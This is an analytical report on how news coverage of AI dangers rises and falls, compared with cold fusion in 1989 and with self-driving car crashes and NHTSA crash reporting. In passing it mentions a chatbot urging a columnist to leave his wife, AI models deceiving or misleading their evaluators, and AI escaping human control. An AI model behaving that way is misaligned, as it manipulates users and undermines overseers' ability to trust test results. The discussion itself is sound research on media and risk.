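- Journalists and users were fascinated by eerie behaviour, as when Microsoft's chatbot urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife.
- Reporters described competition between companies as a battle. Bareis found this more in the newspaper's own framing than in the executives' words. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, even told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him.
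- Well-known people predicted either salvation or catastrophe.

Bareis argues that extinction warnings added to the hype, partly because they portrayed chatbots as immensely powerful. His definition of hype covers fear as well as hope, which makes this conclusion easier to reach. Because he chose articles that focused on chatbots' abilities or included interviews with prominent figures, his study helps explain how the hype worked but can't show how much of the newspaper's AI coverage was hype.

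The three studies also cover different periods. The 208 articles end five months before ChatGPT's release, the Manchester and Groningen study includes about ten months after it, and Bareis's articles all come from the boom. The press may have been fairly sober in 2021 and excitable in 2023. Vicsek and colleagues knew of no study that had tested another period for hype and disappointment in the same way.

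### Which stories disappear first?

News waves and cascades mainly explain why coverage rises, and competition for space mainly why it falls. Downs's cycle and the supply of company news can account for both. The possible causes of a fall have different consequences for warnings about AI:

| Cause of the fall | Likely effect on warnings | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| People see what safety would cost | They fall even if product news continues | Falls |
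| A bigger story takes the space | They fall along with other AI news | Stays about the same |
| Reporters run out of similar incidents | They fall within weeks | Returns to its earlier level |
| Companies have less to announce | They fall less than product news | Rises |

The last row needs some caution. Of the 208 articles in the American sample, about 77, or 37 percent, emphasised costs. If companies had gone quiet and all 52 articles quoting only people with a stake had disappeared, with everything else unchanged, about 66 of the remaining 156 articles would have emphasised costs. That is 11 fewer articles, but the share would have risen to 42 percent.

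That is a small rise for such a drastic change, and most of the "costs" were not dangers. The most common was that AI didn't work very well, which 53 percent of all the articles mentioned. Only 9 percent mentioned unforeseen risks or AI running out of control. In a slump, newspapers could easily become more critical of AI while writing less about its dangers.

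## What happened to coverage of cold fusion?

Coverage can also collapse because scientists conclude that the claim behind it is false. This happened to cold fusion in the spring of 1989, within about six weeks.

On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, said at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the sun, at room temperature. Their apparatus was a small cell of heavy water with palladium and platinum electrodes. Physicists believed that fusion needed enormous heat or pressure, so if the two chemists were right, physicists were wrong about something basic and the world had a nearly limitless source of cheap energy.

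Bruce Lewenstein, who studies science communication at Cornell University, built an archive of the news reports, faxes, interviews and electronic messages that followed the cold fusion announcement. Lewenstein (1996) argues that reporters took an active part in the affair, especially in the first weeks. That paper, *Horká historie studené fúze*, is the Czech translation of a 1992 article.

### Science by newspaper

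The *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* ran the story on the morning of the press conference, and Dan Rather opened that evening's CBS news with it. Pons and Fleischmann had not yet published a paper, and they withheld some details because they wanted patents. Other scientists had to work out the experiment partly from news reports.

Two young chemists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) started work the next morning from a *Los Angeles Times* article, according to *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*. The article didn't fully describe the liquid in the cell, so they guessed, wrongly. A faxed copy of the Utah paper reached their group about a week later. In late April the group built a replica of the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, and studied videotapes of local TV news to see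 where the thermometers went. Rumours arrived by telephone, fax and BITNET, a computer network for universities, and the chemists kept building new cells to test them.

Some journalists became go-betweens for scientists. Steven Jones, a physicist at Brigham Young University, was making a much more modest claim. David Ansley of the *San Jose Mercury News* obtained a manuscript by Jones and faxed it to researchers at Stanford and Caltech. In return, he wanted to see their work and hear their opinions. He also took scientists' technical questions to a vice-president of the University of Utah and passed on the answers. Other reporters pressed the journal *Nature*, which was reviewing papers from both Utah groups, for daily progress reports. Lindley, who was an editor at *Nature*, recalls in *Role of the press in cold fusion saga* that many of these reporters thought peer review was a fuddy-duddy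 procedure for suppressing revolutionary ideas.

### Six weeks of "fusion confusion"

The first results to reach the newspapers were mostly favourable. On 10 April chemists at Texas A&M University reported excess heat, and a team at Georgia Tech reported neutrons, a sign of fusion. Neither team had looked for what the other found. Two days later, 7,000 chemists cheered Pons at a meeting in Dallas. By the end of April about a dozen laboratories had publicly reported some kind of success.

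Georgia Tech withdrew its claim within days because its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed. Texas A&M's first team took longer to back down. Headline writers called the situation "fusion confusion". On 19 April the *Los Angeles Times* reported a wave of support for Pons and Fleischmann. Four days later the same reporter wrote that scientists at leading institutions were increasingly frustrated at failing to reproduce the experiment.

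Reports of success came out first because a team that saw extra heat could call a press conference that afternoon, while a team that saw nothing tended to assume it had made a mistake and try again. Charles Barnes, a Caltech physicist, remembered his group asking, "What are we doing wrong?" Someone who counted announcements in mid-April would have thought the evidence favored cold fusion, although several of the experiments that later discredited it were already running.

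Specialists also heard the doubts before newspaper readers did. On 12 April, the day of the cheering in Dallas, researchers from Caltech, IBM, Bell Laboratories and the European physics laboratory CERN compared objections at a small conference in Erice, Sicily. American newspapers gave the meeting little coverage. Richard Garwin of IBM described it in *Nature* on 20 April and said he was betting against confirmation.

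Reporters may have been more sceptical of cold fusion than their articles suggested. The National Association of Science Writers' *Research On Reporting* describes a study by James Dearing of 393 articles in 26 American newspapers about three maverick theories (cold fusion, an earthquake prediction and an alternative theory of AIDS). Of the 44 journalists who returned usable questionnaires, 78 percent said that the theorists and their theories were not credible, but most of the stories were more supportive than critical. The figures combine all three theories, so the gap between reporters' views and their stories could be larger or smaller for cold fusion alone.

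### The night in Baltimore

On 26 April Pons and Fleischmann appeared before a committee of the US House of Representatives with the University of Utah's president, Chase Peterson, who asked for $25 million in public money for a cold fusion centre. Nathan Lewis, who led the Caltech chemists, stayed up all night watching a recording of the hearing. His group had planned to publish its refutation in a journal before speaking publicly, but because of Peterson's request Lewis presented it earlier, at the American Physical Society's meeting in Baltimore on 1 May.

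*Time*, *Newsweek* and *Business Week* all had cover stories on cold fusion that day. In the evening Steven Koonin, a Caltech theorist, told the physicists that they were suffering from "the incompetence and perhaps the delusions" of Pons and Fleischmann, as The Scientist's *The Tempest In A Test Tube* reported. Lewis then turned to the chemistry, arguing that the Utah pair had failed to stir their solution, so a single thermometer could give a misleading reading, and had calculated their largest heat outputs rather than measuring them. More than half of the audience of two or three thousand left after his talk.

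According to the American Physical Society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989), nearly forty speakers over two days offered "very little support" for the Utah experiment. One of them, Douglas Morrison of CERN, theorized that wrong results spread in three stages. A striking announcement and several quick confirmations come first, then roughly equal numbers of positive and negative results, and finally an avalanche of negative ones. Unlike Gartner's curve, Morrison's does not end in a recovery.

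Steven Kellogg, a Caltech physicist, turned on CNN in his hotel room after midnight and saw that the emphasis had already shifted to the sceptics. Lewenstein's weekly count of articles in eight American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, fell sharply after the meeting. Many reporters had heard a clear, organised case from people they trusted and decided the story was over.

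Later in May, when most of the news media had moved on, researchers met for three days in Santa Fe, New Mexico, for the first systematic discussion of the technical questions. Several groups still reported unexplained heat, others reported fusion products without heat, and the meeting ended without agreement. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, in the June issue of Physics Today, said that "the euphoria is quickly fading" but that the varied results still suggested some mystery.

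### After the reporters left

Technical papers on cold fusion peaked in the middle of that summer, after newspaper coverage had collapsed. More than 600 had appeared by October 1991. Lewenstein writes in *Cold fusion saga* that media attention gradually faded but scientific attention didn't.

That is a little too strong. Papers were published an average of 5.2 months after submission, so some that appeared in the autumn described work from the spring. Submissions were falling, and by the end of 1989 far fewer groups were taking part. But the delay can't explain two more years of experiments and conferences. A smaller group of researchers, at places such as Texas A&M, Los Alamos and laboratories in India and Japan, carried on with little attention.

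Newspapers returned to cold fusion when something happened, and they preferred disputes to scientific results. A cold fusion conference at Brigham Young University in October 1990 received almost no coverage. That same week, Pons failed to appear at a review of Utah's cold fusion institute, and newspapers widely reported his "disappearance". Columbia University's *Cold Fusion*, a reading list for journalism students, includes a front-page *New York Times* story about ethics from 1991 and a *Times* article for the tenth anniversary in 1999. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle includes similar bursts of renewed interest, though he was describing unsolved problems, not a failed invention.

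### The money

Government funding followed a different timeline from news coverage. Utah committed $5 million on 7 April 1989, fifteen days after the press conference. The US energy secretary, James Watkins, asked for an expert review on 24 April, when coverage was still heavy. In its interim report in July, the panel found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source and advised against special research centres, though it favoured modest funding for some experiments. Newspapers treated the report as the end of cold fusion, but six days after its release, Utah gave its $5 million to the new National Cold Fusion Institute.

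The panel nearly split over its final report in November. Its co-chair Norman Ramsey, who had just won a Nobel Prize, threatened to resign unless the panel added a preamble he had written, which acknowledged that it was not yet possible to say that all the claims had been "convincingly either proved or disproved". Congress never provided the $25 million. Peterson resigned as university president in June 1990 because of trouble over the institute's finances. The institute, which had opened after the press lost interest, ran out of money and closed a year later, having lasted about two years.

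Public money came back much later, in small amounts. Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*, trace the revival:

| Date | Funder or reviewer | Scale and result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | US Department of Energy, second review | 18 reviewers; a third at least "somewhat convinced" by evidence of nuclear reactions; nearly all open to funding well-designed proposals |
| 2015–2019 | Google | About 12 projects and 30 researchers; no evidence of cold fusion |
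| 2020–2024 | European Union | Nearly €4 million for one project and €5.7 million for another |
| 2022–2023 | ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research | About $10 million for eight projects |

Adjusted for inflation, the ARPA-E money is somewhat less than Utah committed in 1989. Google kept its programme confidential until the researchers published in *Nature* in 2019. They reported no sign of the effect but thought the original debunking might have been premature, because nobody had reliably produced the conditions that supporters say the effect needs. One of the European projects cited Google's involvement in its public description. Messinger and colleagues think Google's name made it safer for other scientists to work on the subject.

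They are not neutral. Two of the three belong to a team in the ARPA-E programme, and they believe that scientists dismissed the field too quickly. Their best argument concerns what counted as a failed replication. Pons and Fleischmann reportedly said in 1989 that they saw excess heat in only 10 to 20 percent of the palladium cathodes they tried, and a well-known negative study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested just one. Even if the effect were real, a single cathode would show nothing 80 to 90 percent of the time. With ten cathodes, the chance that all would show nothing drops to between 11 and 35 percent.

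This is a good objection to the MIT test but a weak one to the whole record. Caltech ran a long series of cells, some for more than 300 hours, and found nothing, as did many other laboratories. Bad luck can't plausibly explain all of those results. A missing ingredient could explain them, but Google's researchers looked for one with modern equipment and didn't find it.

### Why AI forecasts are harder to settle

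Coverage of cold fusion collapsed quickly because Pons and Fleischmann had made a specific claim that others could check. By the standard theory, fusion that produced as much heat as they reported should also have released around ten trillion neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre of palladium. They reported about ten thousand, a billion times fewer, and later lost confidence even in that figure. A suitable palladium rod for testing the claim cost $120. Caltech, which had a neutron detector 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's, found no neutrons from its first cell.

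The check was less conclusive than the speed of the collapse suggests. Ramsey pointed out in his preamble that supporters themselves described the effect as erratic, so they could dismiss any failed experiment as having failed for unknown reasons. Reporters accepted a persuasive case from respected experimenters without waiting for a strict disproof.

No experiment comparable to building a cold fusion cell can test whether some future AI system will escape human control. Researchers can test today's systems, for instance by checking whether a model deceives its evaluators, but a reassuring result doesn't show what a more capable model would do, and an alarming one doesn't establish that a catastrophe is coming. Probability forecasts are even harder to refute. A forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of an AI disaster by 2030 thinks it probably won't happen, so its absence wouldn't prove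 the forecast wrong. Many people judged OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in 2025 to be weak, but a weak launch is evidence about the pace of progress and only indirectly about the danger.

It is hard to imagine a meeting on AI risk that would convince most reporters there was nothing left to cover, as the Baltimore meeting did for cold fusion. Warnings about AI could therefore stay in the news longer, or they could fade without anyone having answered them. We can't infer which from cold fusion, because it was a promise of cheap energy and not a warning of harm. Once the promise looked empty, most newspapers had little reason to keep checking.

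The case is more useful for judging whether high stakes are enough to hold attention. Messinger and colleagues use "Big Bang, Low Bar" to mean that the worse it would be to dismiss a claim wrongly, the less evidence it should need to stay under consideration. One of them, the philosopher Huw Price, also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and many people who worry about AI reason this way. Editors in 1989 evidently did not. Cold fusion promised cheap energy for the whole world, about as large a benefit as anyone could offer, yet most of them dropped the story within weeks of hearing that it probably wasn't true.

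## How did the press cover self-driving cars and their crashes?

Self-driving cars are a closer parallel to AI than cold fusion because they frighten people as well as excite them. Companies said the cars would save lives, and one of the cars killed a pedestrian while reporters were still covering that promise.

### Promises and a death

Gartner put autonomous vehicles at the top of its hype cycle in August 2015. According to Korosec's *The most hyped emerging technology of 2015* (2015), Gartner's analysts thought the cars were five to ten years from mainstream adoption and blamed prominent media coverage for inflating expectations.

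Companies made bolder claims. In 2016 Ford promised a ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. By late 2017 Tesla was taking advance orders for a "full self-driving" upgrade, as Bellis recounts in *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles*, and Uber and Google's sister company Waymo were preparing to launch driverless taxis, or robotaxis.

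On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators later found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Five days later, a Tesla hit a concrete barrier in California, killing its driver. The Tesla was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but needs a human to pay attention throughout.

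The companies then scaled back their plans. Uber cut its testing drastically and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Waymo launched a taxi service in Phoenix in December 2018, but it kept safety drivers in the cars and served only some of its existing test customers. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, admitted that a car able to drive anywhere in any conditions might never exist.

### The French newspapers

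Two French researchers, Lesteven and Thébert, happened to be collecting articles about self-driving cars when Herzberg died. *Who cares about AVs?* (2022) draws on 2,236 articles from six national dailies between 2012 and November 2017. It also draws on about 2,600 articles from a wider range of publications, and 43,363 tweets, from December 2017 to early May 2018.

Coverage in the six dailies grew about fiftyfold between 2012 and 2017, to almost 1,000 articles a year. The sharpest acceleration began in 2015, when carmakers were showing off prototypes. The business papers were more enthusiastic than the general ones. Most of this coverage was therefore driven by promises about the technology, before the Tempe crash.

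The share of articles that mentioned safety fell from 2014 onwards, but it was still about half in 2017, when the dailies published almost 1,000 articles on self-driving cars. That makes close to 500 articles mentioning safety, more than the total of about 330 they published on self-driving cars in all of 2015. So the number of articles mentioning safety rose while their share fell, much as in the imaginary newspaper whose AI coverage tripled. The measure is crude, because software assigned the themes by keyword and would also have counted an article promising safer roads.

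News of the Tempe crash reached France on 19 March. All the major publications covered it within two days, mostly by quoting the same dispatch from the news agency AFP. Interest had dropped by the third day. It revived on 22 March, when police released a video of the crash, and again on 27 March, after Arizona banned Uber's tests.

Lesteven and Thébert did not count this coverage as one of Vasterman's self-amplifying news waves, because attention fell too abruptly and the later waves were modest rebounds that did not build on the first. The Tesla death got a smaller response than Herzberg's, and few articles connected the two. Kepplinger and Habermeier's work on earthquakes and traffic accidents suggests that a second death should attract more interest. The Tesla crash may still have received more coverage than it would have if Herzberg's death had not come first. Reporters also had a decent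 reason to treat the cases separately, since a prototype robotaxi and a driver-assistance system are different products.

Newspapers and Twitter users reacted differently to promises and crashes. Newspapers published 106 articles about the Tempe crash and 26 about the Consumer Electronics Show, a January trade fair in Las Vegas. Twitter users posted more about the fair (7,685 tweets) than about the crash (5,998). Many tweets about the fair were self-promotion or expert opinions on technology, whereas the crash drew in people who didn't usually post about self-driving cars. In the four days after the crash, more than 4 percent of the accounts in the sample posted per day, compared with an average of 1.22 percent.

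One example from the French data shows how a cautious forecast can turn into hype. In December 2017 the business daily *Les Echos* reported a consultancy's estimate that robotaxis could reduce sales of new cars by 32 percent by 2030. Two tweets from the newspaper's side got 8 and 10 retweets. A popular commentator got 130 retweets for writing that robotaxis *will* reduce sales by 32 percent and that owning a car to use it for 20 minutes a day was ridiculous.

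German newspapers were similarly positive most of the time. Of 359 articles on autonomous driving in five German newspapers and news sites between May 2017 and October 2018, 59 percent mentioned at least one opportunity and 35 percent at least one risk. About 42 percent didn't indicate how automated the vehicle was, so readers often couldn't tell a robotaxi from a car with driver assistance. In the two weeks after an accident, the tone became more negative, especially in headlines, but the balance of arguments in the articles didn't change.

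### Fear outlasted the news

American drivers' fear of self-driving cars lasted much longer than French newspapers' interest. The American Automobile Association, a motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In late 2017, 63 percent said yes. That rose to 73 percent in April 2018, a few weeks after the two deaths, and was still 71 percent in January 2019.

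Early in 2017, a year before Herzberg died, the same poll had found 78 percent afraid, so the crashes may only have interrupted a decline. The polls also can't separate the effect of Herzberg's death from that of the Tesla driver's death or the industry's broken promises that year, and they come from a different country than the article counts. Still, the increase in fear had barely faded after ten months, while the largest burst of French coverage lasted about three days.

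### Cruise, and the return of the robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Much of the later coverage was about what Cruise had told the authorities, with little about the human driver who had hit the woman first. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash and accused it of withholding footage of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

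Waymo kept expanding, and European coverage of self-driving cars grew as well. Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann (2026) collected 2,921 articles from popular online media in the 27 EU countries for 2024 and 2025. Of these, 1,670 were from 2025, a third more than in 2024. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the European Parliament's science-media service jointly published their report, *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis*.

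Company news produced the biggest peaks in coverage. On 11 October 2024, after Musk unveiled Tesla's "Cybercab", the sample contained 53 articles, compared with a daily average of four to five. None of the nine main peaks the researchers describe followed a crash. A sentiment algorithm rated 47.3 percent of the articles neutral, 38.2 percent positive and 14.4 percent negative. Negative coverage rose around safety investigations, trade tensions and protests against Waymo in Los Angeles, but these spikes were usually short.

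The European figures don't prove that crashes had become less newsworthy, because few robotaxis were operating in Europe and neither year had a death as prominent as Herzberg's. The French count ends in May 2018, the German one in October 2018, and the European one begins in January 2024, so none of them covers the industry's worst years or the weeks after the Cruise crash.

By November 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and was in trouble with regulators again. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a California freeway on 5 November. The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It also pointed to a car that had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Another driver had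 filmed that incident, and it spread on social media. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo stressed the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the company's second freeway halt in California that year. The Associated Press and *Newsweek* published stories on 17 November, the day the DMV announced the ban and twelve days after the cars entered the construction zone. At least in this case, an event in which nobody was hurt became national news because of the regulator's announcement.

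### The bills that failed and the order that stayed

Congress tried to write a law for self-driving cars while expectations were high. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act without a recorded vote. It would have let each manufacturer eventually sell up to 100,000 cars a year that were exempt from some safety standards, and stopped states from setting their own rules for how self-driving cars performed. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, that October.

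The Senate bill never reached a vote, and both bills expired at the end of 2018. Several Democratic senators had objected before Herzberg's death that the Senate version was too weak on safety, so her death can't be the only reason the bills failed. The crash probably made the senators' case easier to argue. The surge of attention to safety at most helped stop a bill meant mainly to get the cars on the road sooner, and it did not produce a federal safety law.

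In June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, such as Waymo's, and more advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. It remains in force as NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

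| Type of crash | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Makers of either kind of system; operators of automated vehicles | Five days after learning of it |
| A vehicle needs towing | Automated driving only | Five days after learning of it |
| Lesser crash with over $1,000 of damage, or in which the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Automated driving only | Middle of the following month |

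A company that fails to report can face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation. In an early test of the requirement, Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports on the San Francisco crash. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Required reporting relies on companies to describe their own accidents honestly, but it also lets the government punish those that don't.

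In early 2025 there was speculation that the Trump administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but NHTSA amended it instead. The agency dropped the requirement to report some crashes within a day, stopped asking for monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report, and no longer required reports of many minor bumps. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the aim was to help manufacturers "develop faster" while advancing safety, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

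In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies under the order and forecasts about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. NHTSA publishes the data monthly, with some details removed.

Most of these reports describe events that no newspaper would cover. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. A Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Atlanta at 3:46 a.m. when another car rear-ended it, and a passenger reported a moderate injury. One such report is of little interest, but a few hundred might reveal a defect. NHTSA says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations.

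### Did crashes or promises drive safety coverage?

Promises accounted for most of the growth in French coverage of self-driving cars up to 2017 and for the largest European peaks in 2024 and 2025. Crashes affected the timing and tone of bad news, and in France one crash produced four times as many articles as a major trade fair. But crashes explain only part of the safety coverage. Investigations, protests and permit decisions also prompted it, and many articles mentioned safety when nothing had gone wrong.

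The claim about the order is harder to establish. The order didn't exist during the retreat of 2018, so it can't have filled that gap, and no one has compared the monthly reports with article counts since. The reports also don't allow simple comparisons between companies, because they leave out how many miles each fleet drove. A company with more crashes may only have more cars. NHTSA says the order is an early-warning system and was never designed to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

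The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing. No car hit anyone, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 after seeing a media report about one of the incidents, and Waymo issued a software recall that December.

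On 6 November 2026 the agency opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. It did so because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The order and the press depend on each other. NHTSA uses news stories to check that companies are reporting what they should. Under the order, a media report of a serious crash can start a company's five-day reporting deadline, whether or not the company has confirmed it. If local reporters stopped covering robotaxis, companies would still file crash reports, but the regulator would be less likely to notice a car that failed to stop for a school bus or a company that had left something out of its reports.

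### Better cars are safer cars

The most serious flaw in the comparison with AI is that capability affects danger differently. A self-driving car hits fewer people as it improves. In 2018 the same failing therefore gave people reason for both disappointment and fear, since the Uber car killed Herzberg partly because it was bad at recognising pedestrians. With AI, disappointing progress can reduce fear, because people who fear a loss of control expect the danger to grow as the systems improve.

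Crashes are also easy to count. NHTSA defines one as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, and police and insurers often keep their own records. If an AI model misleads the people testing it, someone has to decide whether that was an incident, how serious it was and whether it would have mattered outside the test. Whoever writes a reporting duty for AI developers would have to settle those questions before it could produce a useful count.

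Self-driving cars were also a small subject for the press, accounting for only about 9 in every 100,000 articles in the European sample. Lesteven and Thébert concluded that in France the cars had not yet become a subject of real public interest. Coverage of a specialised subject may fade quickly after a crash because few reporters cover it full time. AI affects far more people's work, so coverage of it might not fade as quickly.

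Regulators could learn from Herzberg's death because the crash killed a single person. Arizona stopped Uber's tests within eight days, investigators examined the crash, and other companies could change their cars. The catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers might not leave a chance to correct mistakes afterward. News coverage of those risks therefore has to come before the event and rely on experiments, forecasts and the reputations of the people giving the warnings.

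## Does coverage of AI's dangers rise and fall with excitement about its abilities?

Newspapers published far more about AI's dangers after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because their coverage of AI as a whole grew so much. It is less clear whether coverage of the dangers shrinks when excitement fades, because hardly anyone has counted the articles during a slump.

One multiplication separates interest in AI from interest in its dangers:

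safety articles = all AI articles × safety share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 5 percent of them, or 50, are about its dangers. Some years later they publish 10,000 articles about AI, and 8 percent, or 800, are about its dangers. The number of articles about its dangers has grown sixteenfold, because AI coverage grew by a factor of 10 and their share of it grew by a factor of 1.6.

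Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they can split the 16-fold rise between volume, which grew 10-fold, and the share, which grew 1.6-fold. The base-10 logarithms are 1 for volume, about 0.2 for the share, and about 1.2 for the total. Volume therefore accounts for about 83 percent of the rise (1 divided by 1.2), and the share accounts for the other 17 percent.

When safety coverage falls, it also helps to separate the amount of AI coverage from the share of it that discusses safety. If AI coverage then halves from 10,000 articles to 5,000 and the share stays at 8 percent, 400 safety articles remain. If AI coverage holds steady but the share drops back to 5 percent, 500 remain. The totals are similar, but editors have lost interest in AI in the first case and only in warnings about it in the second.

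### Before ChatGPT

AI went through two long slumps, or "winters", in the twentieth century, both brought on by disappointment with what it could do. In the 1970s the British and American governments cut funding for AI research after years in which results fell far short of promises. Money returned in the early 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. These were expensive to maintain and useless in situations their rules didn't cover, and by the end of the decade the market for the special computers that ran many of them had collapsed.

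Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 30 years of *New York Times* coverage, including much of the second AI winter. Discussion of AI increased sharply from 2009. One of the researchers wrote in a HackerNoon article of the same title that the share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. In recent years, worries about losing control of AI, ethical concerns and fears about its effect on work had all grown, but so had hopes for its use in healthcare and education.

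Hopeful and fearful coverage of AI grew during the same boom, at least in one newspaper. This doesn't show that one caused the other, and some of the best-known warnings came before the press took much interest in AI.

In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the newspaper database Nexis for articles that combined AI with the phrase "existential risk". The earliest British article, from 2007, was about a television series on the future. In 2012 Cambridge academics and a co-founder of Skype set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called a centre for Terminator studies. In May 2014, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists warned in The Independent against dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year.

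None of these warnings depended on a product launch, but newspapers didn't necessarily repeat them widely. Nerlich found more than 2,000 English-language articles on existential risk from AI between 2005 and June 2023, with a clear rise from about 2017. Coverage of AI in general was also growing, and yearly counts by Vicsek and colleagues climbed from about 2016 to a peak in 2019. This would fit with newspapers covering existential risk more because AI in general had become popular. But Nerlich's figures don't include the total number of AI articles, so the share about existential risk could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. British newspapers published only about 200 of the articles, or roughly one a month over 16 years.

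AI coverage then declined until ChatGPT's release. Another research team, using a somewhat different set of publications, put the earlier peak in 2018. In the sample from July 2021 to June 2022, the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a system that can do whatever humans can do) were almost absent, and usually appeared in criticism of unrealistic visions. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned a fear of massive job losses, a prominent prediction in the 2010s. Several articles treated AI's slow progress as good news because it would preserve jobs.

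Talk of superintelligence was rare in the sampled articles, as we would expect during a trough in the hype cycle if fear depends on excitement. Reporters were describing failures such as IBM's Watson, which hadn't lived up to its publicity. But the coders read articles from only one year. Without a matching sample from 2019, we can't tell whether talk of superintelligence had declined or had always been rare in these newspapers.

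### The ChatGPT surge, divided in two

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the only episode for which someone has measured both excitement about AI's abilities and coverage of its dangers. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India, spanning the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

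The paper's abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average in the paper rose by a factor of 6.4, from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it.

The researchers measured coverage of danger with software that labels each sentence by the kind of situation it describes, such as someone giving a warning or something being at risk. They picked out the labels for danger and related subjects such as deception, weapons and crime. The share of articles with at least one of these labels in a sentence about AI rose from 37.7 percent before the launch to 44.8 percent afterwards.

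Multiplying the figures gives about 50 articles a month on AI's dangers before the launch and 377 after it, a 7.6-fold increase. Growth in the volume of AI coverage accounts for 91 percent of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

The danger labels were broad, however, and could include a sentence about AI catching fraudsters. Two people therefore read 400 of the labelled sentences and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One said it was in 35 percent of the sentences from before the launch and 64 percent of those from after it. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

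By these judgments, the share plays a much larger role. If the same proportions held for articles, those presenting AI as dangerous would have grown from about 12 or 13 percent of the total to about 30 percent. This is a rough assumption because an article contains many sentences.

| Example | Growth in AI articles | Growth in share | Growth in danger articles | Part due to volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
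| Invented numbers | 10× | 1.6× | 16× | 83% |
| Popular sites, any danger label | 6.4× | 1.2× | 7.6× | 91% |
| Popular sites, AI as the source of danger (rough estimate) | 6.4× | 2.2× to 2.6× | 14× to 17× | 66% to 70% |

In every row, most of the growth in danger coverage came from growth in AI coverage overall. But the share of AI coverage that discussed danger also rose after ChatGPT, so reporters had become more inclined to call AI dangerous.

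Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to worries about particular uses, such as AI-assisted fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. Sentences about broad or unspecified dangers from AI also roughly doubled as a share of those the two readers examined, from 13 to 28 percent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's.

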